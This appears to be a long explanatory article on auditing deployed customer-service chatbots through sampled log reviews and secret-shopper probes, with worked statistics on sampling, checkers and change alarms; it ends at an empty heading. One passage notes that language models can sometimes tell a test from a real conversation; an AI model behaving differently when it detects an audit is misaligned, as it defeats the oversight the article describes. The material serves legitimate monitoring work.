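# Auditing deployed AI systems: checking logged conversations against rules and testing with secret shopper probes

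## Two ways to check an AI system already in use

Auditing a deployed AI system means systematically checking, after release, whether it behaves as its operator's policies and the law require. An organisation that runs a customer chatbot can do this in two main ways. It can check the answers in a sample of real customer conversations against written rules. It can also use test customers, usually automated ones, to ask questions whose right answers the organisation already knows, much as a shop chain uses mystery shoppers. Both methods differ from filters, which block a bad answer before the customer sees it, and from tests that stop once the system goes live.

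*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claim decided by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, shows the kind of error an audit should find. On 11 November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died that day, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot wrongly said that a passenger who had already travelled could still apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Its answer linked to the airline's own page on bereavement travel, which excluded requests made after the trip. Moffatt bought the tickets, applied for the refund on 17 November and exchanged emails with the airline into the new year. On 5 February 2023 Moffatt sent a screenshot of the chat. Three days later an employee conceded that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and wrote that the airline had noted the issue so that it could update the chatbot.

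Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot told customers. The tribunal disagreed, found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and ordered it to pay C$812.02 in damages, interest and fees. The chatbot had linked to the correct page, but the tribunal saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another.

So 89 days passed between the chat and the admission, and it took a persistent customer with a screenshot to get there. Which audit would have found the error first? A review of stored conversations could have found it on 11 November, or earlier if another customer had already asked the same thing. It would have needed a stored copy of the chat, a sample that happened to include it, and a rule about claims made after travel. A test customer could have found the error before any real customer met it,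 because the correct policy was already on the website and anyone writing test questions from that page could have asked about late claims. On timing, then, the test customer has the edge, provided that somebody thinks of the question. (It is an easy question to think of now.)

The number of test questions needed would have depended on the kind of chatbot. Air Canada didn't tell the tribunal what kind it was, and *A Word of Caution*, a note on the case by the law firm McMillan, points out that the decision leaves unclear whether the chatbot used AI at all. If it returned fixed text, one question would have been enough. A chatbot built on a language model can answer the same question correctly one time and wrongly the next, so one correct reply is only weak evidence that its other replies are correct.

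### Logs, rules, probes and ideal answers

The log is the stored record of real interactions with a deployed system. A good log includes the messages and their times. It also includes the model version, the documents the system retrieved and its tool calls (requests to other software, such as a booking database). Without these details, an auditor may see that an answer was wrong but be unable to find out why.

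In a log audit, the auditor samples logged interactions and checks them against expected-output rules, which are written conditions that an acceptable answer must meet. For Air Canada, one such rule might have been that an answer about bereavement fares must not offer the reduced fare to someone who applies after travelling. The checker that applies these rules may be code, a language model or a human reviewer.

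In a probe audit, also known as the secret shopper method, the auditor poses as an ordinary user and starts test conversations, called probes, with the live system. Before sending a probe, the auditor defines the ideal answer, either as a reference answer or as a list of points the reply must contain and points it must avoid. For a probe about late bereavement claims, the reply would have to say that the airline does not accept them, and it must not mention a 90-day window.

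The author of a rule does not know what customers will ask, so the rule has to fit every conversation on its subject, including rambling ones and ones that raise three problems at once. An ideal answer can be much more exact because it has to fit only the question that the auditor wrote, but it covers much less.

A failure is an interaction in which the system's answer is unacceptable under the policy in force at the time. Customer satisfaction is a poor substitute for that standard. Moffatt, for example, had no reason to be unhappy with the chatbot in November. An answer can also fail by omission, such as when it explains how to claim a refund but leaves out the deadline. A checker's flag doesn't prove a failure, because the rule may be badly written or the checker may misread the answer. The failure rate is the share of interactions that are failures, and it means little unless the reader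 knows which interactions are included in the total.

Some people call log audits "reactive" because they rely on questions from real users, and probe audits "proactive" because the auditor asks the questions. The term "reactive" can be misleading, since a log audit doesn't have to wait for a complaint. An airline, for example, can run one every night.

"Log audit" and "probe audit" are descriptive labels, not established standard terms. The closest published pair is in Cen and Alur's *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), a paper on what access auditors need. It separates retrospective audits, which evaluate a system's past behaviour, from prospective ones, which it calls proactive. Log audits fit the retrospective class well, and the paper allows for such audits to be continuous, periodic or prompted by an event. Probe audits fit the prospective class less neatly. That class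 covers tests before release and tests on situations that have not yet arisen, whereas a probe tests a system already in use and may well repeat a question that customers ask every day.

### Older versions of both methods

Both methods are older than chatbots. Telephone companies were reviewing their operators' conversations decades ago. The Christian Science Monitor's *Workers squawk as bosses monitor their telephone `manners'* (1987) describes a supervisor listening to a directory assistance operator, without the operator's knowledge, while the operator's keystrokes appear on the supervisor's screen. Congress was considering a bill on the subject that year. *The Electronic Supervisor* (1987), from Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, examined the wider practice of using computers to measure how fast or how accurately employees work.

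Sampling recordings at least partly replaced listening live. The Office of the Auditor-General's *The contact centre's quality control programme* describes a New Zealand example that has nearly all the parts of a log audit. Quality coaches evaluated 15 recorded calls per qualified employee every six months, and five calls a month for each trainee. They scored every call against all the documented criteria, and a user guide helped different coaches interpret the criteria in the same way. The procedure would work almost unchanged for logged chats, with a checker in place of the coach, but the sample would need to be larger. Fifteen calls may be enough to show a coach what one employee needs to learn, but a chatbot handles the whole range of customers' questions, and fifteen conversations could easily miss an error on an uncommon subject.

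The probe descends from mystery shopping. Douglas's *Mystery Shoppers*, a survey of people who do the work in the UK, traces the practice to the 1940s, and *Demystifying Mystery Shopping* (2014), by the security company Pinkerton, says its original purpose was to catch dishonest employees. In *Mystery Shopping as a Strategic Management Practice in Multi-Site Firms*, Block, Friebel and colleagues (2022) estimate that companies pay for 40 to 80 million visits a year. They divided the roughly $2 billion spent worldwide on mystery shopping agencies in 2016 by a price of 25 to 50 euros a visit. The range is rough because that price came from the three retail chains they studied.

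The mystery shopper poses as an ordinary customer and makes exact checks against criteria that the company has specified. Douglas explains that the aim is to collect facts, such as how long the queue was or which greeting the employee used, whereas a customer survey collects impressions. She also notes that a visit is a snapshot and may not be representative, that shoppers forget things before they write their reports, and that staff try to spot the shopper. A chatbot audit avoids the memory problem because the auditor keeps a full transcript. But the test conversations may still not be representative, and language models can sometimes distinguish a test from a real conversation.

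Medical researchers have worked out the scripting in more detail. Rankin, Mosier-Mills and colleagues (2022), in *Secret shopper studies*, draw on more than 20 of their own studies, in which callers posed as patients or relatives to find out who could get an appointment. They first choose a single primary outcome, such as whether a clinic accepts Medicaid, the US public insurance for people on low incomes. They then write a realistic case and change one variable at a time. In one study, callers phoned each urgent care centre twice about a father with symptoms of a strangulated hernia. He had private insurance in one call and Medicaid in the other, and everything else stayed the same.

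Before the main study, the researchers pilot the script on real clinics and write standard replies to the unforeseen questions that come up. Callers ask for an actual appointment, avoid hypothetical questions about policy, and keep a conversational tone. They wait at least two weeks between calls to the same clinic, preferably calling on a different weekday and at a different hour.

Secret shoppers hide their purpose because people behave differently when they know they are being watched, which researchers call the Hawthorne effect. Rankin and colleagues cite an audit in which orthopaedic surgeons' offices described their Medicaid policy one way in a faxed survey and another way when a simulated Medicaid patient rang for an appointment. This is a good reason to test a live service in disguise. However, the medical design compares two callers with each other and needs no correct answer. A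 chatbot probe uses the kind of script found in these medical studies, but its marking scheme comes from retail secret shopping.

### What guidance exists

The World Economic Forum's *Chatbots RESET* (2020), a framework for healthcare chatbots with ten principles and 75 recommended actions, outlines both methods. For accountability, it recommends that human auditors inside the organisation review the chatbot's workflows at least once a year and be open about whether the chatbot keeps learning or stays fixed. For explainability, it recommends testing chatbots with standardized queries, setting an acceptable range of performance, and investigating any deviation from that range.

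That amounts to a probe audit with an added alarm. The yearly review is less like a log audit, because a workflow is part of the chatbot's design and an auditor could inspect it without reading any conversations. The framework also leaves the hard choices open, including how many queries to run and what range of results is acceptable. A yearly interval made some sense in 2020, when, according to the Forum, many health chatbots limited their use of AI to keep their information consistent and curated. A year is a long time to wait with a system whose model or source documents change every few weeks.

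More than five years later, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) examined monitoring practice across AI systems generally in its report AI 800-4. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) concludes that best practices, validated methods and even common terminology are still nascent. Practitioners reported that they lacked trusted standards to monitor against, that it was often unclear what to measure, and that they did not always know what to do after finding an anomaly. The report leaves open how often to check, how to balance automated and human checks, and how monitoring differs from auditing.

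Rao and colleagues point out that operators often lack ground truth, a trusted set of correct answers for judging a live system's output. This affects log audits most, because customers may ask anything and nobody has prepared the correct answers. A probe audit avoids the problem for the questions it includes, because the auditor writes the correct answers in advance.

The NIST report draws on broad but fairly soft evidence from 87 papers and three workshops held in April and May 2025, the largest with 157 attendees. The organisers did not record the sessions and worked from notes and shared documents. The report is a careful catalogue of what practitioners find difficult, but it does not measure how many organisations audit their chatbots or how well. Some of the practice will have changed since the workshops.

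### An invented airline

To illustrate the trade-off between the two methods, suppose an airline's chatbot handles 100,000 conversations a month. In 500 of them, the customer asks about a refund after travel. The airline's policy rules out such refunds, but the chatbot gives 150 of these customers a wrong answer that leaves them believing they can claim one. It answers the other 350 correctly.

The chatbot fails in 150 of the 500 conversations about refunds after travel, or 30 per cent, but those failures make up only 0.15 per cent of all conversations. An auditor who reads logged conversations at random will therefore find one in about every 667, on average. Probes about refunds after travel will get a wrong answer about three times in ten, if the chatbot treats them exactly as it treats customers' questions.

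The probe seems to do well here only because the auditor picked the right subject in advance, and this one accounts for half a per cent of the traffic. Someone reading the logs doesn't have to pick the subject, because customers have already brought it up. The reader can also count how many people asked, which no number of probes will reveal. At the start of the month's audit, the airline knows only the figure of 100,000 and has to find out the 500 and the 150.

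## Choosing which logged conversations to check

The airline's staff can't read every conversation. At two minutes each, 100,000 conversations would take about twenty people a month of full-time work. A language model could check them all, but it makes mistakes, and people would still have to read a sample to estimate how many. The airline therefore has to choose which conversations people read, and how it chooses limits what it can claim afterwards.

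### The unit and the period

An auditor can sample single turns (one customer message and the reply), whole conversations, or everything a user has written to the system. Turns are quick to check, but a random sample of them over-represents people who send many messages. *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 249,834 conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. Conversations about high-stakes tasks averaged 12.4 turns, against 6.5 for tasks with no lasting consequences. A randomly chosen turn is therefore, on average, nearly twice as likely to come from a given high-stakes conversation as from a given conversation with no lasting consequences.

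The skew between people can be much worse. In *RealCompanion*, Behnam, Huang and colleagues (2026) published ten people's conversations with an AI companion over periods of up to 120 days. Two of the ten account for 73 per cent of the 27,218 messages, so a random sample of messages would come mostly from their conversations.

The unit also limits which failures an auditor can recognise. In the companion conversations, only 3.4 per cent of users' messages depended on something said earlier, outside the current thread. When one did, the earlier message was a median of 2,157 messages back. Someone reading only that day's chat could not tell that the companion had misremembered. Even one user's history can be too narrow. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a network of automated accounts that used Claude to write spam for search engines, a kind of coordinated misuse that no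 single conversation reveals.

Most of an airline's customers come with one problem, so the conversation is a sensible unit to check. Linking repeat visits is still worthwhile where privacy rules allow, because a customer who asks the same thing again the next day may have got a poor answer the first time.

The sampling period should begin after the last change to the model, its source documents or the policy. Otherwise the failure rate averages results from two different systems. The period should also be long enough to be typical. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used 1.5 million Claude conversations from a single week, 12 to 19 December 2025. A week supplies plenty of data at that volume, but an airline's sample from only the week before Christmas would not represent the rest of the year.

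### Random samples and the rule of three

In a simple random sample, every conversation has the same chance of selection. Suppose the airline reads 1,000 of the month's 100,000 conversations, and 150 of the 100,000 gave customers wrong answers. It will find 1.5 of these failures on average. The chance that it finds none is (1 − 0.0015)^1000, or about 22 per cent.

What can the airline conclude from a clean sample? If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n acceptable conversations in a row is (1 − p)^n. The 95 per cent upper bound is the rate at which that chance drops to 5 per cent:

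(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 1,000 clean conversations, the upper bound is 0.3 per cent, or 300 failures a month, which is twice the true number. The airline would need 2,000 clean conversations to lower the bound to 0.15 per cent. The rule assumes that the conversations were selected at random and that the reader would have noticed a failure.

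Researchers who test models for rare failures have the same problem. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports that 2,000 sampled responses per model typically contain no failure, and that a count of zero does not give a failure rate. For a fixed relative precision, the number of responses to label is inversely proportional to the failure rate. An estimate with a relative standard error of 20 per cent needs about 25 failures, which for the airline means reading nearly 17,000 conversations. If the chatbot failed a tenth as often, the whole month's log would contain only 15 failures.

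Variation between answers to the same question can hide failures too. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) examined 4,923 prompts to which a model had given no unsafe answer in five tries. When up to 150 answers were sampled per prompt, 790 of the prompts (16 per cent) produced at least one unsafe answer, but the overall share of unsafe answers barely changed. A random sample of single answers is therefore good for estimating a failure rate, but an auditor shouldn't assume a question is safe because the one logged answer to it was fine.

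### Reading more of the risky conversations

The airline will find many more failures if it can pick out the 500 conversations about refunds after travel. If it reads 100 of those at random, it will find about 30 failures. This method is called stratified sampling, in which the auditor divides the log into groups, or strata, and draws a separate random sample from each. Suppose the airline uses its other 900 readings for the remaining traffic and finds no failures there.

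| Stratum | Conversations | Read | Chance of selection | Failures found | Each stands for | Estimated failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds after travel | 500 | 100 | 20% | 30 | 5 | 150 |
| Everything else | 99,500 | 900 | 0.9% | 0 | 110.6 | 0 |

The airline has found 30 failures in 1,000 readings, but 3 per cent is twenty times the true rate, because it over-read the refunds on purpose. To undo this, it counts each failure once for every conversation that the failure stands for. A refund conversation had a one-in-five chance of selection, so it stands for five. Asgari, Olsthoorn and Panichella (2026), in *Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks*, give the general formula, the Horvitz–Thompson estimator:

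estimated failure rate = (1/N) × Σ (yᵢ / πᵢ)

N is the number of conversations in the log, yᵢ is 1 if sampled conversation i is a failure and 0 if it isn't, and πᵢ is the chance that conversation i is selected. The sum is over the sampled conversations. Here the sum is 30/0.2 = 150, and dividing by 100,000 gives 0.15 per cent.

The zero in the table is an imprecise estimate. By the rule of three, finding no failures in 900 readings is compatible with up to about 330 failures among the other 99,500 conversations, and a single failure in those readings would have added 111 to the estimate. The airline knows its number of refund failures to within about 20 either way (one standard error), but it knows much less about failures in the other conversations.

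An airline that wants the most precise overall rate from its 1,000 readings can divide them using Neyman allocation, which gives each stratum a share proportional to its size times √(p(1 − p)), where p is the stratum's failure rate. With guessed failure rates of 30 per cent for refunds and 0.1 per cent for the rest, refunds get about 68 readings, compared with five if the split were by size alone. The formula requires the failure rates the auditor is trying to measure, so in practice the auditor first estimates them from a small pilot or last month's figures. An airline that mainly wants examples to fix can ignore the formula and read more refunds.

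Instead of using strata, an auditor can give each conversation its own chance of selection, based on a risk score such as the model's uncertainty, and weight the results in the same way. When the chances differ a lot, a single failure that had a tiny chance of selection can dominate the estimate. The Hájek estimator divides by the sum of the weights instead of by N, which introduces a slight bias but makes the estimate vary less from sample to sample.

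Asgari and colleagues compared 13 selection schemes, some of which adapt to earlier results, on 17 models that classify computer code. No scheme was best in every case. The statistical sampling schemes made the estimates more robust without systematically finding fewer failures. The study covered only classification tasks with known labels, not generated text, so it is weak evidence about chatbots. Still, it suggests that auditors should try simple strata before spending much on a sophisticated scheme.

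An auditor can also use separate samples to estimate a rate and to find cases to study, as Behnam and colleagues did. Their random sample of 1,169 messages gave them the 3.4 per cent rate but only 40 cases. To find more, they used a second sample enriched with messages likely to depend on the past, and they left this sample out of the rate estimate.

Weighting can't correct every unrepresentative sample. *Criterion Validity of LLM-as-Judge for Business Outcomes in Conversational Commerce* (2026) drew on 59,316 logged service chats with human agents, of which 319, or about 0.5 per cent, had led to a verified conversion (the business result the company wanted). The researchers sampled 25 converted chats and 35 others, and they warn that the resulting conversion rate of 42 per cent doesn't reflect the real one. Weighting could correct for this oversampling. But the researchers also excluded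 converted chats with fewer than five user messages and unconverted chats with fewer than eight. Weighting can't correct for that, because those shorter chats had no chance of selection.

### Complaints, thumbs-down and other triggers

Triggered sampling selects conversations for checking after a specific event, such as a keyword appearing, the customer complaining or clicking thumbs-down, or the chatbot handing over to a human. This method finds particular failures with little effort, but it can be misleading when used to estimate how common they are.

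Checking only the conversations that customers complain about can understate the failure rate. A customer misled about a refund, as Moffatt was, has no reason to complain until the airline rejects the claim, while a customer correctly told that there is no refund may well complain immediately. Suppose that 500 customers ask about refunds and 150 are misled. If 4 per cent of the misled customers and 20 per cent of the other 350 complain about the chat, the airline receives 76 complaints, of which six concern failures. The failure rate among the complaints is about 8 per cent, but the real rate for refund questions is 30 per cent.

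If the airline knew those two complaint rates, it could calculate the true counts as 6/0.04 = 150 and 70/0.20 = 350. It can't learn the rates from the complaints, so it has to read some conversations that nobody complained about.

The airline can easily fix this by making the complaints a stratum. It reads all 76 and a random sample of the other conversations, so every conversation has a known chance of selection and the Horvitz–Thompson formula works again. The same method works for keyword searches. A search for "refund" misses customers who ask for "my money back", but a random sample of the conversations without the keyword will include some of them and let the airline estimate roughly how many there are.

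Real feedback is biased in more than one direction. An attendee at one of the workshops behind the NIST report said that people tend to ignore pop-up surveys or answer them only when they're unhappy. The report also cites research suggesting that people stay silent when reporting is too much work or when they don't know they can report.

User dissatisfaction is also an unreliable guide to which conversations to check. Sharma and colleagues looked for conversations that could leave users with distorted beliefs, or in which users handed moral judgments and personal decisions over to the AI. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe signs of these problems got a thumbs-up more often than the baseline. An auditor who pulled only the thumbs-down conversations would therefore have found these problems less often than one who sampled the whole set at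 random. The problems also seemed to become more common in the feedback data between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues could not say why, but one possibility is that different people had started giving feedback.

Checking conversations that were handed over to a person can similarly miss confident wrong answers. A hand-over happens when the chatbot can't answer or the customer gives up on it, and a customer who believes a wrong answer has no reason to give up.

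A trigger is much more useful when auditors know how much it misses. Sharma and colleagues first ran a small model over the 1.5 million conversations to discard irrelevant ones, such as purely technical requests, and then had a larger model rate the rest. When checked against labelled examples, the small model kept almost 90 per cent of the relevant conversations. An auditor can therefore correct for the missed ones by raising the final count by about a ninth.

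### Finding strata in unlabelled traffic

This assumes that the airline can find the 500 refund conversations, but logs don't come sorted by topic. Auditors usually use clustering software to group similar conversations, then treat the groups as strata.

Later systems followed the design of Clio, which Anthropic described in December 2024. A language model first extracts several attributes of each conversation, such as its topic and language. Clio then converts the topic description into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. The k-means algorithm groups nearby embeddings into clusters. A model gives each cluster a title and a summary, and Clio arranges the clusters into a hierarchy from broad to narrow. In a test on 19,476 synthetic chats with known topics, Clio put 94 per cent in the right category, against 5 per cent for random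 guessing. Tamkin and colleagues estimated that a run on 100,000 conversations, the number the airline handles each month, costs $48.81.

The benefit can be large because failure rates often differ sharply between topics. In the December 2025 sample, Sharma and colleagues found moderate or severe signs of the problem they studied in about 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1 per cent of those on software development. Software made up about 40 per cent of the traffic, so someone checking a simple random sample would spend about two-fifths of their time on conversations that rarely showed the problem.

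For the 2026 study by Shao and colleagues, Anthropic ran Clio with 17 attributes and obtained 891 clusters. The researchers tuned the instructions for each attribute on ten public conversations, raising agreement with human labels from 56 per cent to 100. They tested on the same ten conversations, so the 100 per cent doesn't show how accurate the labels would be on new ones. An auditor who uses such labels as strata should first read a few conversations from each stratum to check that the label fits.

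Newer tools give stronger privacy guarantees. *Urania* (2025) follows Clio's approach but adds differential privacy, which mathematically limits how much adding or removing a single conversation can change the output. *CALLIOPE* (Cohen, Doroshenko and colleagues, 2026), a tool from Google, does not use embeddings. Instead, a language model picks keywords from each conversation, proposes topics from the most common keywords, and assigns each conversation to a topic. It then repeats the process within each topic. In its developers' own tests, CALLIOPE matched or beat Urania on most measures, and its advantage was clearest under strict privacy settings.

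But the privacy protections make Clio and Calliope less useful to an auditor. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of attacks on Clio, explains that Clio removes clusters with few chats, for example fewer than 50, and Calliope suppresses rare keywords. An auditor would like to see rare topics because a random sample is most likely to miss them. The differentially private version of Calliope also can't reveal which conversations belong to which topic. An airline could use it to estimate how many customers asked about refunds, but not to find and read a hundred of those conversations. Cohen and colleagues also describe a version without the privacy guarantee. An operator with the right to read its own logs could use that version, or take the list of topics and sort the conversations itself.

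Even good clusters group conversations by topic rather than by error. Suppose the software puts 5,000 refund conversations into one cluster, whether the customer asked before or after travelling. If the cluster contains only the 150 failures, a reviewer who reads a hundred of its conversations will find about three failures instead of 30. Still, three failures with the same cause are enough to suggest a narrower stratum for next month.

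### Watching for change

To find out next month whether the chatbot has got worse, the airline should compare failure rates within each stratum, because the overall rate can change with the mix of questions even if the chatbot hasn't changed. If a storm triples the refund questions to 1,500 and the chatbot still gets 30 per cent of them wrong, failures on those questions rise from 150 to 450.

Checking repeatedly makes false alarms more likely. An airline that runs a test with a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm on fresh data every week has a 93 per cent chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Adding new data to the old and checking again doesn't solve this because, as *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) points out, an ordinary confidence interval is valid only for a sample size fixed in advance. The auditor needs what *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026) calls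 an "anytime-valid" alarm, whose false-alarm guarantee holds however often the operator checks.

One such alarm is a running score. Suppose the airline has repaired its refund answers, will tolerate a failure rate of up to 5 per cent, and wants to know if the rate reaches 15 per cent. The score starts at 1. After checking each conversation, the auditor multiplies the score by the probability of that result at a 15 per cent failure rate divided by its probability at 5 per cent. A failure is three times as likely at the higher rate, so it triples the score. An acceptable answer multiplies the score by 0.85/0.95, or about 0.89. The alarm goes off when the score reaches 20.

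As long as the true rate stays at or below 5 per cent, the score does not grow on average. By Ville's inequality, the chance that it reaches 20 and sets off the alarm at any point in the system's life is then at most one in twenty. Three failures in a row at the start set off the alarm, since 3 × 3 × 3 is 27. If the rate is 15 per cent from the start, the alarm takes about 50 conversations on average, and at 30 per cent about 14.

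The auditor rarely knows in advance how bad a deterioration will be, so *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) averages the score over a range of worse rates. Its proof doesn't require results to be independent, which is useful because the same customer may appear several times in a log.

After a long period of acceptable behaviour, the score reacts slowly to a change. After 100 conversations at the tolerated rate of 5 per cent, it falls to about 0.006, and a jump to 15 per cent would then take about 120 more conversations to detect. Change-point methods address this. A classic one from the 1950s resets the score to 1 whenever it falls below 1, so it detects late changes sooner. However, it will eventually give a false alarm if it runs long enough, so the operator can control only the average interval between false alarms. *Sequential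 statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) describes monitoring as choosing an alarm threshold that balances false alarms against delay.

Anytime-valid methods have held up in tests, although on model updates rather than live customer traffic. In *Pay Only for Disagreement* (2026), the method raised no false alarms in 2,406 simulated comparisons where the new model was no worse than the old one. The error rates were mostly ten to a hundred times lower than the guarantee allowed, so the method was more conservative than it needed to be and probably used more labelled examples than necessary.

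An anytime-valid alarm lets the airline check every day without raising the risk of a false alarm, so how often it checks depends only on how many conversations people have time to read.

(Some research uses "monitoring" for a different task. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, study when to interrupt a single answer or conversation as it unfolds, which is closer to a filter than to an audit.)

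### Conversations that aren't there

Weighting can't make up for conversations that had no chance of being selected. If the airline introduces a new fare rule on Monday, Sunday's log contains no questions about it, however the auditor samples. The same is true of any other question customers haven't yet asked.

Logs also miss what happens to customers who leave. Someone who gets a useless answer may phone the airline next time or book with a competitor, and the log then shows one short conversation and nothing after it. Sharma and colleagues treat their count of users who actually came to harm as a probable lower bound because a person who acts on bad advice may never return to the chat to say so.

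Other conversations take place but never reach the auditor. The original Clio analysis left out business customers, including those whose contracts forbid Anthropic to retain their data. Before Shao and colleagues received their data, Anthropic removed the conversations that broke its usage policies, fewer than 5 per cent of the total. An airline may lose conversations because a session crashed before the software saved it, or because the airline deletes chats after 30 days. A crashed session is more likely than most to have gone badly, so the airline shouldn't assume that the missing conversations resemble the rest. It can at least count them by comparing the log with the web server's record of how many chats began.

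## Checking logged answers against rules

Once the airline has drawn its sample, a checker has to decide which conversations are failures. Suppose the airline's policy is "We do not refund tickets after travel." The checker can't apply that sentence directly, because it is about tickets and the checker has to judge answers.

### From a policy sentence to a rule

The auditor first states when the rule applies, which here is whenever a customer who has already flown asks about a refund. The auditor then defines an acceptable answer, which here must state that no refund is available and must not suggest applying for one. The auditor should also note the dates the policy was in force, so that nobody judges an answer from March by a policy from June.

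Writing the rule tends to expose gaps in the policy. For example, the policy might not say whether a customer who has flown out but not back has "travelled", or whether the answer changes if the airline cancelled the return flight. Only the policy's owners can settle such questions, and a checker that has to guess may answer them differently each time. Some policy language is too vague to check reliably. *interwhen* (2026), a paper on checking a model's work while it runs, gives "prioritize customer satisfaction" as an example.

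In *PolicyGuard*, Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026) split the complete 167-line policy of a fictional airline into 43 requirements by hand. The airline comes from τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks. One requirement allows a cancellation only if the customer booked within the last 24 hours, the airline cancelled the flight, the ticket is business class, or insurance covers the customer's reason. Another forbids cancellation once the customer has flown any part of the trip.

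A program can check 14 of the 43 requirements, such as the limit of five passengers per booking, from the chatbot's tool call alone. The other 29, including all five on cancellation, depend on what the customer and the chatbot said or on a record the chatbot looked up. An airline whose log leaves out the messages or the look-ups can't check many of its rules.

Language models can draft the rules, but people should compare the drafts with the policy. Kang and colleagues had GPT 5.4 write a checklist from the same rulebook. The checklist covered 34 of the 43 requirements exactly, covered eight in part, and omitted one. It also allowed three free bags where the policy allowed four, so an auditor using that rule would flag correct answers and pass wrong ones.

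Testing the rules on cases with known verdicts catches other mistakes. In *Think Before You Act* (2026), a language model turns the airline policy into Python code that checks each change to the database before the chatbot makes it. At first, the code wrongly flagged 11.3 per cent of correct changes. One round of revision cut that to 1.4 per cent on tasks held back for testing. This system and PolicyGuard both stop bad actions before they happen, but a log audit can run the same rules on recorded actions afterwards.

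### Rules from strict to loose

The strictest rules depend only on the text of a reply and give a pass or fail. Code can check that a reply is in the customer's language, that it includes a compulsory notice, or that it doesn't contain a phrase such as "refund after your trip". These checks cost almost nothing to run and give the same verdict every time, but the verdict can be wrong when the wording changes. A ban on that phrase would fail "We can't give you a refund after your trip", which is correct, and pass "just send us the form when you get home", which is wrong.

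More formal code doesn't solve this. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) translates customer-service policies into Datalog, a logic language, which makes the rules precise. But Datalog can't interpret ordinary language. Kang and colleagues make this point about another system that uses Datalog, whose airline rules ended up searching messages for words on hand-made lists. *MemComposer* (2026) uses keywords more sensibly in its instructions for auditing airline conversations. Code looks for signs such as an offer of compensation, and a language model must then check each match against the conversation, because the match may be false.

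Code can also compare the chatbot's claim or action with a database record or tool result. For the refund policy, it can look up whether the customer had flown by the date of the chat and whether the chatbot issued a refund anyway. *interwhen* describes a similar function that takes the order number, the payment source and the destination of the refund, and runs whenever the chatbot cancels an order. Kohl, Kruse and colleagues (2026), in *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents*, write such checks as assertions, statements that must be true of the recorded steps. They group the steps by conversation, so an assertion can cover several turns.

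Code has an advantage over a language model when it can compute the answer. *NOMOS* (2026) reports that its model judge was wrong about structural clauses of a policy in 30 of 77 disagreements, and cites this as a reason to use fixed code.

Code that checks a chatbot's answer has to find the claim in its prose, and even comparing two numbers takes some judgement. *Confidently Wrong* (Wang, 2026) graded answers to financial questions by accepting any number within 2 per cent of the reference. The grader also tried five scales, since a model may write 12 per cent where the reference has 0.12. Wang estimates that 4 to 6 per cent of the resulting labels were still wrong. An airline checking refund amounts would want a tighter tolerance and would face other ambiguities, such as whether £150 is the total or the amount per passenger.

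Comparison with a source document is looser, because the checker has to decide whether one passage supports another. NIST's *Building Evaluation Probes into Agentic AI* describes three such checks. Faithfulness asks whether the source supports the claim, completeness whether the answer conveys the source's full message, and sufficiency whether the source is strong enough evidence for the claim. A language model receives the claim, the source and a strict rubric, and returns a verdict with its reasons. (NIST calls these tools "probes", but they check existing answers and don't ask the system any questions.)

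A faithfulness check would have flagged Air Canada's answer to Moffatt if the checker had compared it with the page the chatbot linked to. The check misses errors that occur because the chatbot retrieved the wrong document. An answer that accurately repeats last year's fare rules would pass even though it is wrong, and the auditor may not notice unless the log records which version the chatbot retrieved.

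The loosest rule is a written rubric. A person or a language model reads the whole conversation alongside the rubric and the policy, then gives a verdict, preferably with a reason for each item. Only this kind of rule can check a requirement like "must not leave the customer believing that a refund is available". It fails when the criteria are vague or the checker lacks part of the evidence.

Kang and colleagues tested how withholding information affects a model checker. The checker vetted each change a chatbot proposed to bookings, in tasks where some change was legitimate. When the checker could read the dialogue, 26 per cent of the attempts succeeded. When they removed the dialogue but left the policy and tool results, none of 104 did. In a separate test, a checker with a checklist but no original policy blocked 60 per cent of the changes. Adding the policy lowered that to 44 per cent,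 and the chatbot still refused everything it should have. A checker auditing logs should therefore receive the full conversation and the policy text along with its rubric.

### Why most flags can be false

A checker's sensitivity is the share of real failures it flags, and its specificity is the share of acceptable answers it leaves unflagged. Its precision, the share of flags that are real failures, depends on both of these and on how common failures are.

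Suppose the airline's checker has 90 per cent sensitivity and 98 per cent specificity, and the airline runs it on the whole month's log. The log contains 150 failures among 100,000 conversations.

| | Real failures | Acceptable answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 135 | 1,997 | 2,132 |
| Not flagged | 15 | 97,853 | 97,868 |
| Total | 150 | 99,850 | 100,000 |

Only 135 of the 2,132 flags are real failures, a precision of about 6 per cent. The checker wrongly flags just 2 per cent of acceptable answers, but acceptable answers outnumber failures 666 to 1.

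The checker is still useful, because a person who reads the flagged conversations finds a real failure in about one in 16, compared with one in 667 when reading at random. Reading all the flagged conversations would take about 71 hours at two minutes each. But the airline mustn't report a failure rate of 2.1 per cent, which is 14 times too high.

Even if the checker were sensitive enough to catch all 150 failures, its precision would rise only to 7 per cent. For half the flags to be real failures, the airline would need a specificity of about 99.86 per cent. It is easier to check only the 500 conversations about refunds after travel, where the rule applies. Among these, the checker raises 135 true flags and seven false ones, a precision of 95 per cent.

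### Recovering the true failure rate

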